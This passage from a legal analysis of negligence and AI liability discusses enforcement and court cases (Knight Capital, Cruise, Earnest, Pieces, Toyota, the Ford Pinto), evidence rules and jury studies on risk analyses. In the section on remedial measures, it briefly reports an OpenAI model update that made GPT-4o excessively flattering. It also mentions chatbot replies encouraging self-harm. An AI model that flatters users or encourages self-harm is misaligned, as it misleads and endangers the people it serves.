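In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

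The SEC wrote that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident. If that check cost $1,000 of staff time, it was worth doing as long as it cut the chance of such a loss by more than one in 460,000. This reasoning relies a little on hindsight, since a company could run thousands of cheap checks and cannot know which one will matter. The lack of two other controls is stronger evidence that Knight failed to take reasonable care, because those controls would have worked whatever had gone wrong. Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it, and it had no automatic cut-off if the firm's total exposure grew too large. The account that absorbed the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and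 lagged when trading was heavy. Staff also had no written guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data for live quotes. The SEC criticised it for fixing that desk's system without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. A developer that corrects one harmful answer after a complaint, without checking for similar ones, is open to the same criticism.

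Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule. A negligence suit would have been very unlikely to produce the same findings, because most of the loss was Knight's own and the other traders who got worse prices lost only money.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

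On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary in the *Nilsson* case. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

The next day, Cruise did not tell regulators about the dragging. The California DMV (2023), which issues permits for driverless cars, wrote that the video it saw at a meeting on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. It learned of the rest from another agency and received the full video ten days after the meeting. A Cruise employee gave a similarly incomplete account by phone to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services.

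Cruise employees also met with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They tried to show the full video, but technical difficulties kept the part showing the dragging from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise sent NHTSA the video that day, but its written report omitted the dragging, as did another report ten days after the crash.

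| Authority | What it had to decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Whether the cars were unsafe and whether Cruise had misrepresented their safety | Suspended both driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | Whether Cruise had misled it by omission | $112,500 penalty |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | Whether the crash reports were complete | $1.5 million penalty and a corrective action plan |
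| US Attorney, November 2024 | Whether Cruise had filed a false record to influence an investigation | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

These authorities applied different standards to the same omission. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023) states that a company can break the commission's rules by leaving out essential facts, even if it did not intend to mislead. That ruling only ordered Cruise to answer the charge. Claims Journal (2024) reported that the eventual penalty was the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Cruise told NHTSA that it had conducted a reasonable review in good faith, the Products Liability Law Reporter notes, but it still agreed to the federal penalty. The criminal charge required intent, which Cruise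 admitted. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case partly because Cruise had investigated itself thoroughly, published the findings and shared some privileged documents.

All three financial penalties were for reporting failures. They totaled $2,112,500, while Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). Losing its permits hurt Cruise more. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date for the suspension, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations and recalled its vehicles nationwide. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported in June 2024 that the passenger permit was still suspended. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing the cost and the competition.

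The DMV also reasoned about safety differently than a negligence court would. It wrote that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a crash involves a pedestrian, and for that reason also took the test fleet off the road. One crash would be weak evidence about most human drivers but is stronger evidence about a fleet whose cars share the same software, because any of them might do the same thing in the same situation. The DMV did not need to prove how much of the woman's injury the dragging caused, which a jury would have had to decide if her claim had gone to trial.

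### Lending models and an advertised error rate

State attorneys general can often reach similar results under consumer-protection law. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that used models to decide who could borrow and at what price. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes allegations that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and had trained them on arbitrary human decisions. The state also objected to a variable that measured how often former students of an applicant's college defaulted on their loans. Applicants with the same income and credit history could get different offers because of where they had studied, and the variable allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

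The Massachusetts allegations went further than the disparate impact rule in *Mobley* because they listed the lack of testing among Earnest's failures to take reasonable measures against unfair lending. Earnest also had "knockout rules" that applicants had to satisfy to get a loan. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office says in the settlement document that these rules applied in the two early stages of a three-stage process. One rule automatically rejected people because of their immigration status.

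Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, abandon that rule and the college variable, write policies for its use of AI, set up a governance structure and report regularly to the state. The agreement was an assurance of discontinuance, which DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) describes as a substitute for a court order.

The Texas case against Pieces Technologies was about honesty more than care. Pieces sells hospitals generative AI that summarises patient records. It had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The Texas Attorney General's Office investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate". Pieces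 denied any wrongdoing and paid nothing. The settlement was announced on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024).

Establishing a rate that low takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 of them and find none. At five minutes each, a clinician would need 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces could have stated a higher rate that its evidence supported. Under the settlement, it must disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Nine states now make broader allegations about safety claims in their suits against OpenAI.

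### The precautions that recur

Most of these cases, and the states' case against Meta, ended in agreements about how the company should run its software. The table separates the precautions an agency said were missing from what the company then had to do, because only the missing precautions are direct evidence of what the agency considered careless. For example, three of the agreements require an outside reviewer, but no agency treated the lack of one as a fault in itself. Knight's duties were mostly indirect, since it had to adopt its consultant's recommendations or propose an alternative.

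| Precaution | An agency said it was missing | Required afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Rite Aid (accuracy), Knight Capital (old code), Earnest (disparate impact) | Rite Aid |
| Monitoring in use | Rite Aid (false matches), Knight Capital (orders leaving the router) | Rite Aid; Knight Capital, through its consultant |
| A way to stop the system | Knight Capital | Rite Aid; Knight Capital, through its consultant |
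| Users who know the system's limits | Rite Aid (store staff) | Rite Aid, Pieces (hospital staff) |
| Written procedures | Knight Capital, Earnest | Earnest; Cruise, through a safety compliance programme |
| Accurate disclosure | Cruise (to regulators), Pieces (to hospitals), Earnest (to rejected applicants) | Cruise, Pieces |
| Independent review | None | Knight Capital, Rite Aid (data security), Meta |

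## Does evidence of testing, documentation and monitoring change the outcome?

Regulators faulted Rite Aid and Knight Capital mainly for failing to make checks. When an injured person sues, both sides also use evidence of the checks a company did make. Suppose the vendor of the triage model tested it before release on the records of past heart attacks and reported that it gave a low priority to 3% of the women and 1% of the men. An engineer proposed sending every patient with jaw pain to a nurse for a second look, but the vendor left that rule out because hospitals had complained about interruptions.

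The vendor's lawyers would offer the test report as evidence of care, especially if competitors had tested less. The patient's lawyers would use it to prove that the vendor knew of the danger and had a workable fix. If a manager had rejected the fix to save money, they would also ask for punitive damages. The patient's lawyers would have a harder case against a vendor that never ran the test. The law may therefore favour companies that don't test, depending partly on what evidence those lawyers can obtain and partly on how jurors react to it.

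### Discovery and privilege

In discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, a party in a US federal court can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the case, and can question witnesses under oath. State rules are broadly similar. Discovery usually gets under way after the judge denies a motion to dismiss, which is one reason defendants fight so hard over that motion. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), writing from the defence side in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn that a company that eventually wins may still have to disclose its design decisions, internal tests and risk assessments long before then. UnitedHealth must produce its AI Review Board's records even though the judge has dismissed the negligence claim.

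A company can sometimes keep an internal safety review secret by claiming privilege, but the available privileges are poorly suited to such reviews. Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a test result does not become secret because an engineer emailed it to the legal department. The work-product doctrine protects documents that a party prepared because it expected litigation. Capital One relied on that doctrine after its 2019 data breach, which the security firm Mandiant investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A test that a developer runs before every release is even harder to describe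 as preparation for a lawsuit.

A few courts have recognised a privilege for candid self-criticism, on the theory that companies will stop examining themselves if plaintiffs can read the results. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to apply it to routine safety reviews carried out before an accident, reasoning that companies had many other reasons to conduct them, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. Medicine is the main exception. Most states protect hospitals' peer reviews, and a 2005 federal statute protects certain safety reports that hospitals send to specialised patient-safety organisations. In the triage case, the hospital's review of the woman's five-hour wait might therefore stay secret while the vendor's review would not.

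### Lost and withheld data

A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if it would normally delete them. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs electronic data that a party should have kept but lost. If the party didn't take reasonable steps to preserve the data, the data can't be recovered or replaced, and the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting lawyers tell jurors about the loss. Under this rule, the judge can go further only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data. In that case, the judge can tell jurors to presume that the data was unfavourable to that party, or decide the case against it.

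Chatbot companies hold large amounts of data of this kind. If an app deletes conversations after 30 days and a dead user's family writes to the company on day 10, letting the deletion go ahead would mean failing to preserve them. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had asked it to erase.

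The remedies differ for withheld data because it still exists. In *Benavides*, the Autopilot case, Tesla argued in its post-trial motion that the judge had found no bad faith in its handling of the crash record. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, which is sharply critical of Tesla, the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025, two months after the verdict, for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla's conduct may have hurt it more at trial than the sanctions did, because the plaintiffs could argue that it showed consciousness of guilt.

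### Fixes made after the accident

Federal Rule of Evidence 407, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, applies when a company fixes a problem after it has hurt someone. If the fix would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use it to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. A company may repair something after an accident that was nobody's fault, and if jurors treated every repair as an admission of fault, companies would have a reason to leave dangers in place. The official notes in Justia's *Rule 407* describe the rule as rejecting the inference that a company admits fault by making a repair.

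The rule has gaps that matter for software updated every few weeks. One is that it does not cover measures taken before the injury, and North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains that the state took this limit from a 1997 federal amendment. If the vendor patches its triage model on 1 March, a patient injured in February cannot use the patch to prove negligence, but a patient injured in April at a hospital still running the old version can. Similarly, the parental controls that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in September 2025 could be evidence in a suit over a later injury.

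The rule also leaves unclear which measures it covers. McQuillan (2023) points out in *Limiting Limited Liability* that the phrase "subsequent remedial measures" appears only in the title and is not defined in the text, so judges reach different results. According to *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, the rule covers new safety devices, changed company rules, dismissals of staff, revised warnings and redesigned products, but generally not reviews or studies conducted after the accident. Jurors might therefore read a vendor's own account of what went wrong with its model but never hear that the vendor patched it. OpenAI published such an account in May 2025, after withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It acknowledged that some testers had thought the model felt slightly off before release.

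Plaintiffs can also use a later fix for purposes other than proving fault, such as contradicting a witness or, if the defendant disputes the point, proving who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible. A defendant can prevent that last use by conceding feasibility. In *Tuer v. McDonald* (1997), a man waiting for heart surgery in a Maryland hospital died after doctors had stopped his blood thinner and an emergency had delayed his operation. The hospital then began keeping such patients on the drug until surgery. Maryland's highest court, applying the state's version of the rule, kept the change from the jury because the doctors had said only that they thought continuing the drug was riskier, not that it was impossible. Similarly, jurors may hear that the triage vendor later introduced a second look by a nurse if the vendor testifies that this could not have worked, but probably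 not if it testifies that the delay was not worth it.

State rules also vary. In Texas, a maker's written notice to a purchaser that its product has a defect is admissible to prove the defect, according to Texas Evidence's *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. In California, the state supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule excluding evidence of later safety measures does not apply to strict product liability. Suzanne Adams was killed by her son, and both their estates are suing OpenAI. Her estate is suing in California state court, where later safety changes could be evidence on a strict product liability claim if the judge treats ChatGPT as a product. Her son's estate is suing in federal court, where federal Rule 407 would ordinarily exclude the same changes.

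### The experts who read Toyota's code

*Bookout v. Toyota* is the best-known trial about software development practice. In September 2007, a 2005 Camry sped out of control and crashed in Eufaula, Oklahoma, seriously injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the throttle. Toyota said in a statement, quoted in Claims Journal's *Toyota Acceleration Defect Caused Deaths and Injury, Lawyer Says* (2013), that multiple independent evaluations had confirmed the system's safety and that its electronics could not cause unintended acceleration in any real-world scenario. NASA engineers working for the federal car-safety regulator had also looked for an electronic cause and reported in 2011 that they had not found one.

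The plaintiffs' experts examined Toyota's code. Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) includes an account by one of them, Michael Barr, a specialist in the computers built into machines. From January 2012, he led seven engineers who read the throttle software in a secure room in Maryland, and produced a report of more than 800 pages. According to Barr's slides, the review covered models from about 2002 to 2010 and took place under confidentiality agreements. A second expert examined how Toyota had developed the software. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a safety consultancy, both experts concluded that the system was defective and dangerous, with many bugs and with gaps in the failsafes that were supposed to contain them.

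On 24 October 2013 jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others (Los Angeles Times, *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case*, 2013). They were due to set punitive damages the next day, but Toyota settled within hours, and no appeals court reviewed the verdict. The verdict form covered product liability and deceit, so the jurors did not decide whether Toyota was negligent, although much of the evidence would have fitted a negligence claim.

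A fault of the kind Barr described could leave no trace in the car, so the experts had to infer from the quality of the code and of Toyota's engineering how likely it was that the software had failed that day. This is a weakness, because poor engineering makes a bug more likely without proving that one caused a particular crash, and a driver can also cause a crash by pressing the wrong pedal. But the experts told jurors what Toyota should have done differently, and Mark Walters never offered expert testimony of that kind in his case against OpenAI.

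An expert could test a language model by running the same conversation through it a thousand times, since nobody can read its billions of numbers the way Barr's team read source code. If 40 of the replies encourage self-harm, the failure rate is 4%, which jurors can compare with the developer's own test results. This works only if the developer has kept the version that the victim used, along with its settings and the full conversation. Och, who works at the law firm Hogan Lovells, makes a similar point for defendants in *Negligence & AI* (2026). Updates and retraining make it hard to tell which system caused an injury, so version histories and audit trails can decide whether a causation argument succeeds early in a case.

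### What Ford's crash tests proved

In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, the plaintiffs proved nearly everything they needed with Ford's own tests. On 28 May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway. A car hit it from behind at roughly 28 to 37 mph, and the Pinto burst into flames. Gray died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe, permanent disfigurement.

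*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the California Court of Appeal opinion that upheld the verdict, describes what Ford had learned before selling the Pinto. In tests at 21 mph, the car's fuel tank moved forward and bolts on the axle assembly punctured it. Ford also tested modified vehicles. One with a rubber bladder inside the tank did not leak at 21 mph, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph. The plaintiffs therefore had proof from Ford's own tests that safer designs were feasible. They also had evidence that a reinforced rear structure, a smooth axle, a better bumper and more crush space would together have cost $15.30 per car and protected the tank in a collision like this one.

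The California Court of Appeal described the industry's standard of care as requiring engineers to change a design that failed such a test and then test it again. Ford ran the tests but did not redesign and retest, so it took only part of the required precaution. Harley Copp, who had run Ford's crash-testing programme, testified that senior managers knew the results and went ahead to save money. Testimony like his can establish who knew about test results when the documents leave that unclear.

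Jurors awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million. On appeal, Ford argued that almost any design decision could count as "conscious disregard" of a possible injury, since a safer design nearly always exists. The appeal judges agreed that the test should be whether injury was probable, not merely possible. But they thought the jury had not been misled, partly because the trial judge had explained that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. Advocate Magazine's *Punitive damages* explains that California plaintiffs now need clear and convincing evidence to win punitive damages, a standard the *Grimshaw* judges had refused to require.

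The appeal judges relied on exhibit 125, which Ford managers discussed in April 1971. It recommended delaying protective linings for fuel tanks until 1976, to save $10.9 million on 1974 and 1975 models. Ford built Gray's car in October 1971, so the exhibit is better evidence of what managers knew by then than of why her car had no lining. The saving was about three times the punitive damages that Grimshaw finally received, although Ford faced other suits. Popular accounts of the case focus instead on a Ford memo that valued a human life at $200,000. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, writes that lawyers used the memo in court to portray Ford as callous, although it concerned fires after rollovers and Ford had written it in response to a proposed federal regulation.

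### Do jurors punish companies for doing the sums?

Viscusi, an economist, believes that cases like *Grimshaw* taught carmakers not to write risk analyses at all. General Motors is one of his examples. A GM memo of 1973 estimated how much it was worth spending per car to prevent deaths in fuel fires. It assumed about 55 deaths for every 5 million cars and also valued each life at $200,000:

55 × $200,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $2.20

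The plaintiffs in a 1999 Los Angeles trial argued that moving the tank would have cost $8.59 per car, so the change failed GM's test. The jury awarded six burn victims $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which a judge later reduced to about $1.1 billion. One juror said, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." Viscusi replies that GM's fault was using the wrong number. Economists at the time of the trial put the value of preventing one expected death at about $7 million, based on the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs:

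55 × $7,000,000 ÷ 5,000,000 = $77

Inflation between 1973 and 2000 explains part of that gap, but even a quarter of $77 is more than twice the price of the fix, so a sound analysis would have shown that GM should move the tank.

Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) tested whether a sound analysis would also have helped GM in court. He gave 489 people eligible for jury service a short description of a fatal car accident that varied by group. In the main versions, the carmaker had not made a $40 million change to the electrical system that would have prevented ten expected deaths, at $4 million per life. Participants learned that a court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much. In a follow-up study with 206 people, Viscusi varied how the company had used its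 analysis.

| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the usual compensation | Unchanged | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Sequel: an engineer's analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
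| Sequel: an analysis, with an explanation that similar ones had led to safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

The carmaker in the third row used the government's own method and still faced the largest awards. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million became an anchor that participants felt they had to exceed to send a message. The explanation in the last row brought the median back to its level with no analysis. The lower share in that row, 76%, may be due to chance, because a nine-point gap is not unusual with about 100 people in each group.

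The experiment is weaker evidence about negligence than people who cite it tend to assume. Participants decided only whether to punish the company after a court had awarded compensation, not whether it had been careless. They also read that the company had later changed its design to remove the problem, which Rule 407 would normally have kept from real jurors. Every version included this detail, so it cannot explain the differences between groups, but it may have raised all the figures.

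MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepts Viscusi's findings for the sake of argument but disputes his explanation. Viscusi attributes them partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. But every participant knew about the deaths, and Viscusi did not measure how likely they thought the accident was, so hindsight bias cannot easily explain why one group awarded ten times as much as another. MacCoun suggests that people may reject the idea of trading lives against costs. If so, better instructions would not change much, and it is less clear that the jurors are the ones making a mistake.

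Another objection is that the scenarios were unrealistic. Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticised the book that reprinted the study alongside related experiments, which the oil company Exxon had largely funded while it was fighting a huge punitive award. He objected that the scenarios were very short, favoured the plaintiff and left out the arguments a defence lawyer would make. He also compared the book's claims with real awards. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998, and just over 7% of them, fewer than two a year, were for product liability. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors did. MacCoun doubts such findings because they compare judges with individual jurors, and deliberating groups are somewhat less prone to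 hindsight bias.

Viscusi's court cases have a similar problem, because jurors awarded punitive damages in every car trial he describes. These trials therefore cannot show how often a risk analysis helps the defendant. Higher courts also threw out several of the awards, including $101 million against GM over a pickup truck's fuel tanks and $250 million against Chrysler over a minivan's door latch. Still, jurors interviewed after the pickup trial kept repeating that "they knew", referring to GM, and a developer with a detailed risk assessment on file has reason to worry about that reaction.

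Viscusi proposes legal protection for companies' safety analyses. If a company's analysis followed the government's method and the safety feature failed the test, the company could show the analysis to jurors, but the plaintiff could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would have no protection. The proposal would give companies less reason to avoid written records, but it would also let the company decide whether jurors saw one of the best records of what it knew.

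### A company's own rules

Companies also create evidence by writing policies. Och warns that plaintiffs will quote internal AI policies and public commitments as the standard of care, and treat stated best practices as duties that the company failed to meet. She advises companies to keep their policies realistic and to be able to prove that they follow them.

Courts have limited this argument. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could treat the store's employee manual as evidence of what ordinary care required. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Jurors could see the manual, but a company may choose to be more careful than the law demands, and its own view of reasonable care does not set the legal standard. The triage vendor could therefore promise to test every update on 10,000 records, test one on 6,000,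 and still have taken reasonable care. However, jurors would know that it broke its own rule, and they may hold that against it even if the judge instructs them correctly.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Testing or monitoring evidence | Its legal role | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Grimshaw* | Failed crash tests; passes by modified cars | Knowledge, feasibility, punitive damages | $2.5 million, plus punitive damages cut from $125 million to $3.5 million | Verdict, upheld on appeal |
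| *Bookout* | Experts' review of code and development | Proof of a defect | $3 million, then a settlement | Verdict; settled before punitive damages |
| *Benavides* | 23 lockouts; a safety agency's recommendation | Knowledge and feasibility | $243 million | Verdict, now on appeal |
| *K.G.M.* | Company documents about young users | Knowledge, punitive damages | $6 million | Verdict, now on appeal |
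| *Dean* (Uber) | Risk score of 0.81 for the ride | Offered as proof of knowledge | Not negligent; $8.5 million on apparent agency | Verdict |
| *Walters* | Expert testimony on reducing errors | Proof of care | OpenAI won, on this and two other grounds | Summary judgment |
| Hangzhou | Guardrails, document retrieval, security filings | Proof of care | Provider won; no harm proved | Final judgment |
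| *Moffatt* | None offered | Its absence supported breach | C$812 | Small-claims decision |
| *Bridges* | No adequate test for bias | Its absence was the breach of the equality duty | Declaration, no damages | Final judgment on appeal |
| Rite Aid | No accuracy test; most alert outcomes unrecorded | Its absence was part of the alleged unfairness | Five-year ban | Settled |
| Knight Capital | Ignored error emails; no second check | Its absence supported findings of weak controls | $12 million penalty | Settled, findings neither admitted nor denied |
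| *Garcia* | Google's research on chatbot dangers | Alleged knowledge | Most claims survived | Motion to dismiss, then settled |
| UnitedHealth | AI Review Board's records | Possible evidence of who decided | Undecided | Discovery |
| *Raine* | 377 flagged messages; allegedly shortened tests | Alleged knowledge and breach | Undecided | Pleadings |

Only five of these rows include a decision on whether the defendant was careless: *K.G.M.*, *Dean*, *Walters*, Hangzhou and *Moffatt*. *Grimshaw* may be a sixth, because the jury considered both negligence and strict liability. Defendants won on carelessness in three of the five. But the plaintiffs in *Walters* and Hangzhou could not prove harm, so they would have lost even if the companies had kept no records of care. Uber's win in *Dean* is the most interesting of the three, because the jury saw a specific internal warning and still did not find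 the company negligent.

Besides proof of knowledge, the plaintiffs in *Grimshaw*, *Benavides* and *K.G.M.* could each point to something the company controlled and could have changed. Dean's lawyers had a harder time doing so. Four verdicts are a small basis for a rule, and the claims and injuries also differed.

The table cannot measure how much difference testing makes, because it contains only disputes that became public. Suppose 100 developers test their models and 100 do not, and that testing halves the number whose models seriously injure someone, from 20 to 10. Suppose also that lawyers take a case only if a document proves the developer knew of the danger, and that such a document exists for all ten injuries in the group that tested but only four of the 20 in the group that did not. Court records would then contain ten suits against developers that tested and four against developers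 that did not, so testing would appear to increase the risk of being sued even though it had prevented half of the injuries. Settlements make court records even less representative, since defendants with damaging records have the most reason to keep them from a jury. Insurers see claims that never reach a judge, so they are better placed than readers of case law to compare companies that test with companies that do not.

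## Does following a published standard or a statute prove reasonable care?

In most American courts, jurors may weigh a company's compliance with a published standard as evidence of reasonable care, but compliance seldom ends the case. If the triage vendor had a certificate showing that it tested its model exactly as the standard recommends, its lawyers would argue that a company that followed the experts' advice cannot have been careless. Legislatures can give compliance more force, and several have recently written AI frameworks into law, though mostly in ways that do not affect a private injury claim.

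### What 107 decisions show

Hurwitz and Lu searched the Westlaw legal database for reported decisions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near words such as "liability", then read the results and kept the 107 cases with a real discussion of standards. Many of these cases are about ladders, forklifts and other ordinary equipment. Hurwitz and Lu warn that the collection is incomplete, too small for econometric analysis and drawn from states with different rules.

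The article also discloses that ChatGPT helped write it. The authors gave ChatGPT their case summaries and outlines, had it look for further patterns, and revised its drafts of the sections that report the survey and apply it to AI. One prompt told ChatGPT that its work contained at least one false citation and asked it to find an example. Some errors seem to remain, including a footnote citing "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to merge two cases that the article names separately elsewhere. The main findings agree with long-settled law, so they are safer to rely on than the article's account of any single case.

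Courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of reasonable care, and they rarely treat non-compliance alone as enough to prove negligence. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), a federal court in Georgia allowed jurors to consider technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), but only as one factor. The court would not have told them that violating a standard was automatically a breach. In *Benavides*, Tesla cited a Society of Automotive Engineers standard to show that a driver must supervise Autopilot at all times. Judge Bloom let Tesla use it over the plaintiffs' objection, and the jury still found Tesla liable.

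Compliance helps defendants more against punitive damages than in proving reasonable care. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), a judge rejected punitive damages before trial because the forklift met the relevant standards. A company that did what a standards committee recommended is hard to portray as indifferent to safety. Courts have also treated a failure to adopt known safety guidance as support for punitive damages.

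### What jurors may hear about a standard

Jurors in a negligence case can usually hear evidence about standards, because the question is how the defendant behaved. States disagree about whether to allow that evidence in design-defect claims. Pennsylvania excludes compliance evidence under *Sullivan v. Werner*. In California, under *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), jurors may hear about industry custom if it helps them judge whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, but the maker cannot use it to argue that it was careful. A Pennsylvania plaintiff might therefore drop the negligence claim and bring only the design-defect claim to keep a vendor's impressive certificate from the jury, if the judge accepts that software is a product.

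A standard published after the injury can help prove what engineers could have built, even though it may not prove what the industry knew. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to show that a more stable design had been feasible. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's supreme court held that an engineering standard from 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974.

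AI cases will often involve standards published after the harm occurred. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024, five months after Sewell Setzer's death. If *Garcia* had gone to trial, his mother could hardly have used the guidance to prove what Character Technologies knew in February 2024. She might have used it to show that a particular safeguard was possible, if her expert could explain why that safeguard would also have worked before his death.

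The standard must also apply to the defendant. Some judges have refused to let plaintiffs cite workplace-safety rules against a machine's manufacturer, because those rules bind employers. AI guidance often assigns different tasks to developers and deployers, so a hospital and its vendor could each argue that a testing recommendation was meant for the other.

### What the NIST and ISO frameworks can prove

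The two best-known AI frameworks describe how to manage risk, but neither sets a maximum error rate for a triage model. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary and groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, published the same year, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, and an outside auditor can certify that the organisation meets them.

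A vendor could therefore follow either framework and still release a model that misranks women's heart attacks more often than men's. Its documents would show it had identified the risk, measured it and recorded a decision to accept it. Jurors would still have to decide whether that decision was reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app whose developer's governance process never covered how to respond to users at risk of self-harm. Compliance proves little if the framework did not make the company examine the danger that hurt the plaintiff.

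In the near future, the frameworks will probably matter most to expert witnesses, who need a recognised method before a judge will let them testify. An expert for Mark Walters could have started from the NIST framework, which appeared about three months before ChatGPT generated the false story about him. But the framework would not by itself have supplied the missing precaution, and judges have excluded experts who listed standards without applying them.

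The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* states that courts already use frameworks such as NIST's to define the standard of care in negligence and strict liability cases. That seems too strong, because Hurwitz and Lu found that courts had adopted few AI frameworks, and the rulings against Character Technologies, Tesla and Air Canada did not depend on one. The law firm Hogan Lovells more cautiously expects courts to build the standard from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony.

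Hospitals show how voluntary guidance could gain more force. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has issued AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) notes that the guidance is not yet a condition of accreditation but could plausibly affect liability. It cites research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, but only 44% had checked it for bias that way. A hospital that skipped the bias check would be in the majority. That would help it if a court applied the professional standard, which defers to accepted practice, but much less under ordinary negligence, where courts since *The T.J. Hooper* have not treated custom as conclusive. If the Joint Commission required the check, it would soon become customary, because hospitals need accreditation to bill insurers.

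Advertising compliance creates another risk. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal judge allowed expert evidence that a seller had promoted its equipment as meeting a safety standard without testing whether it did. An AI company that calls its model "aligned with NIST" should expect a plaintiff to ask for the test results.

### When breaking a statute is a breach

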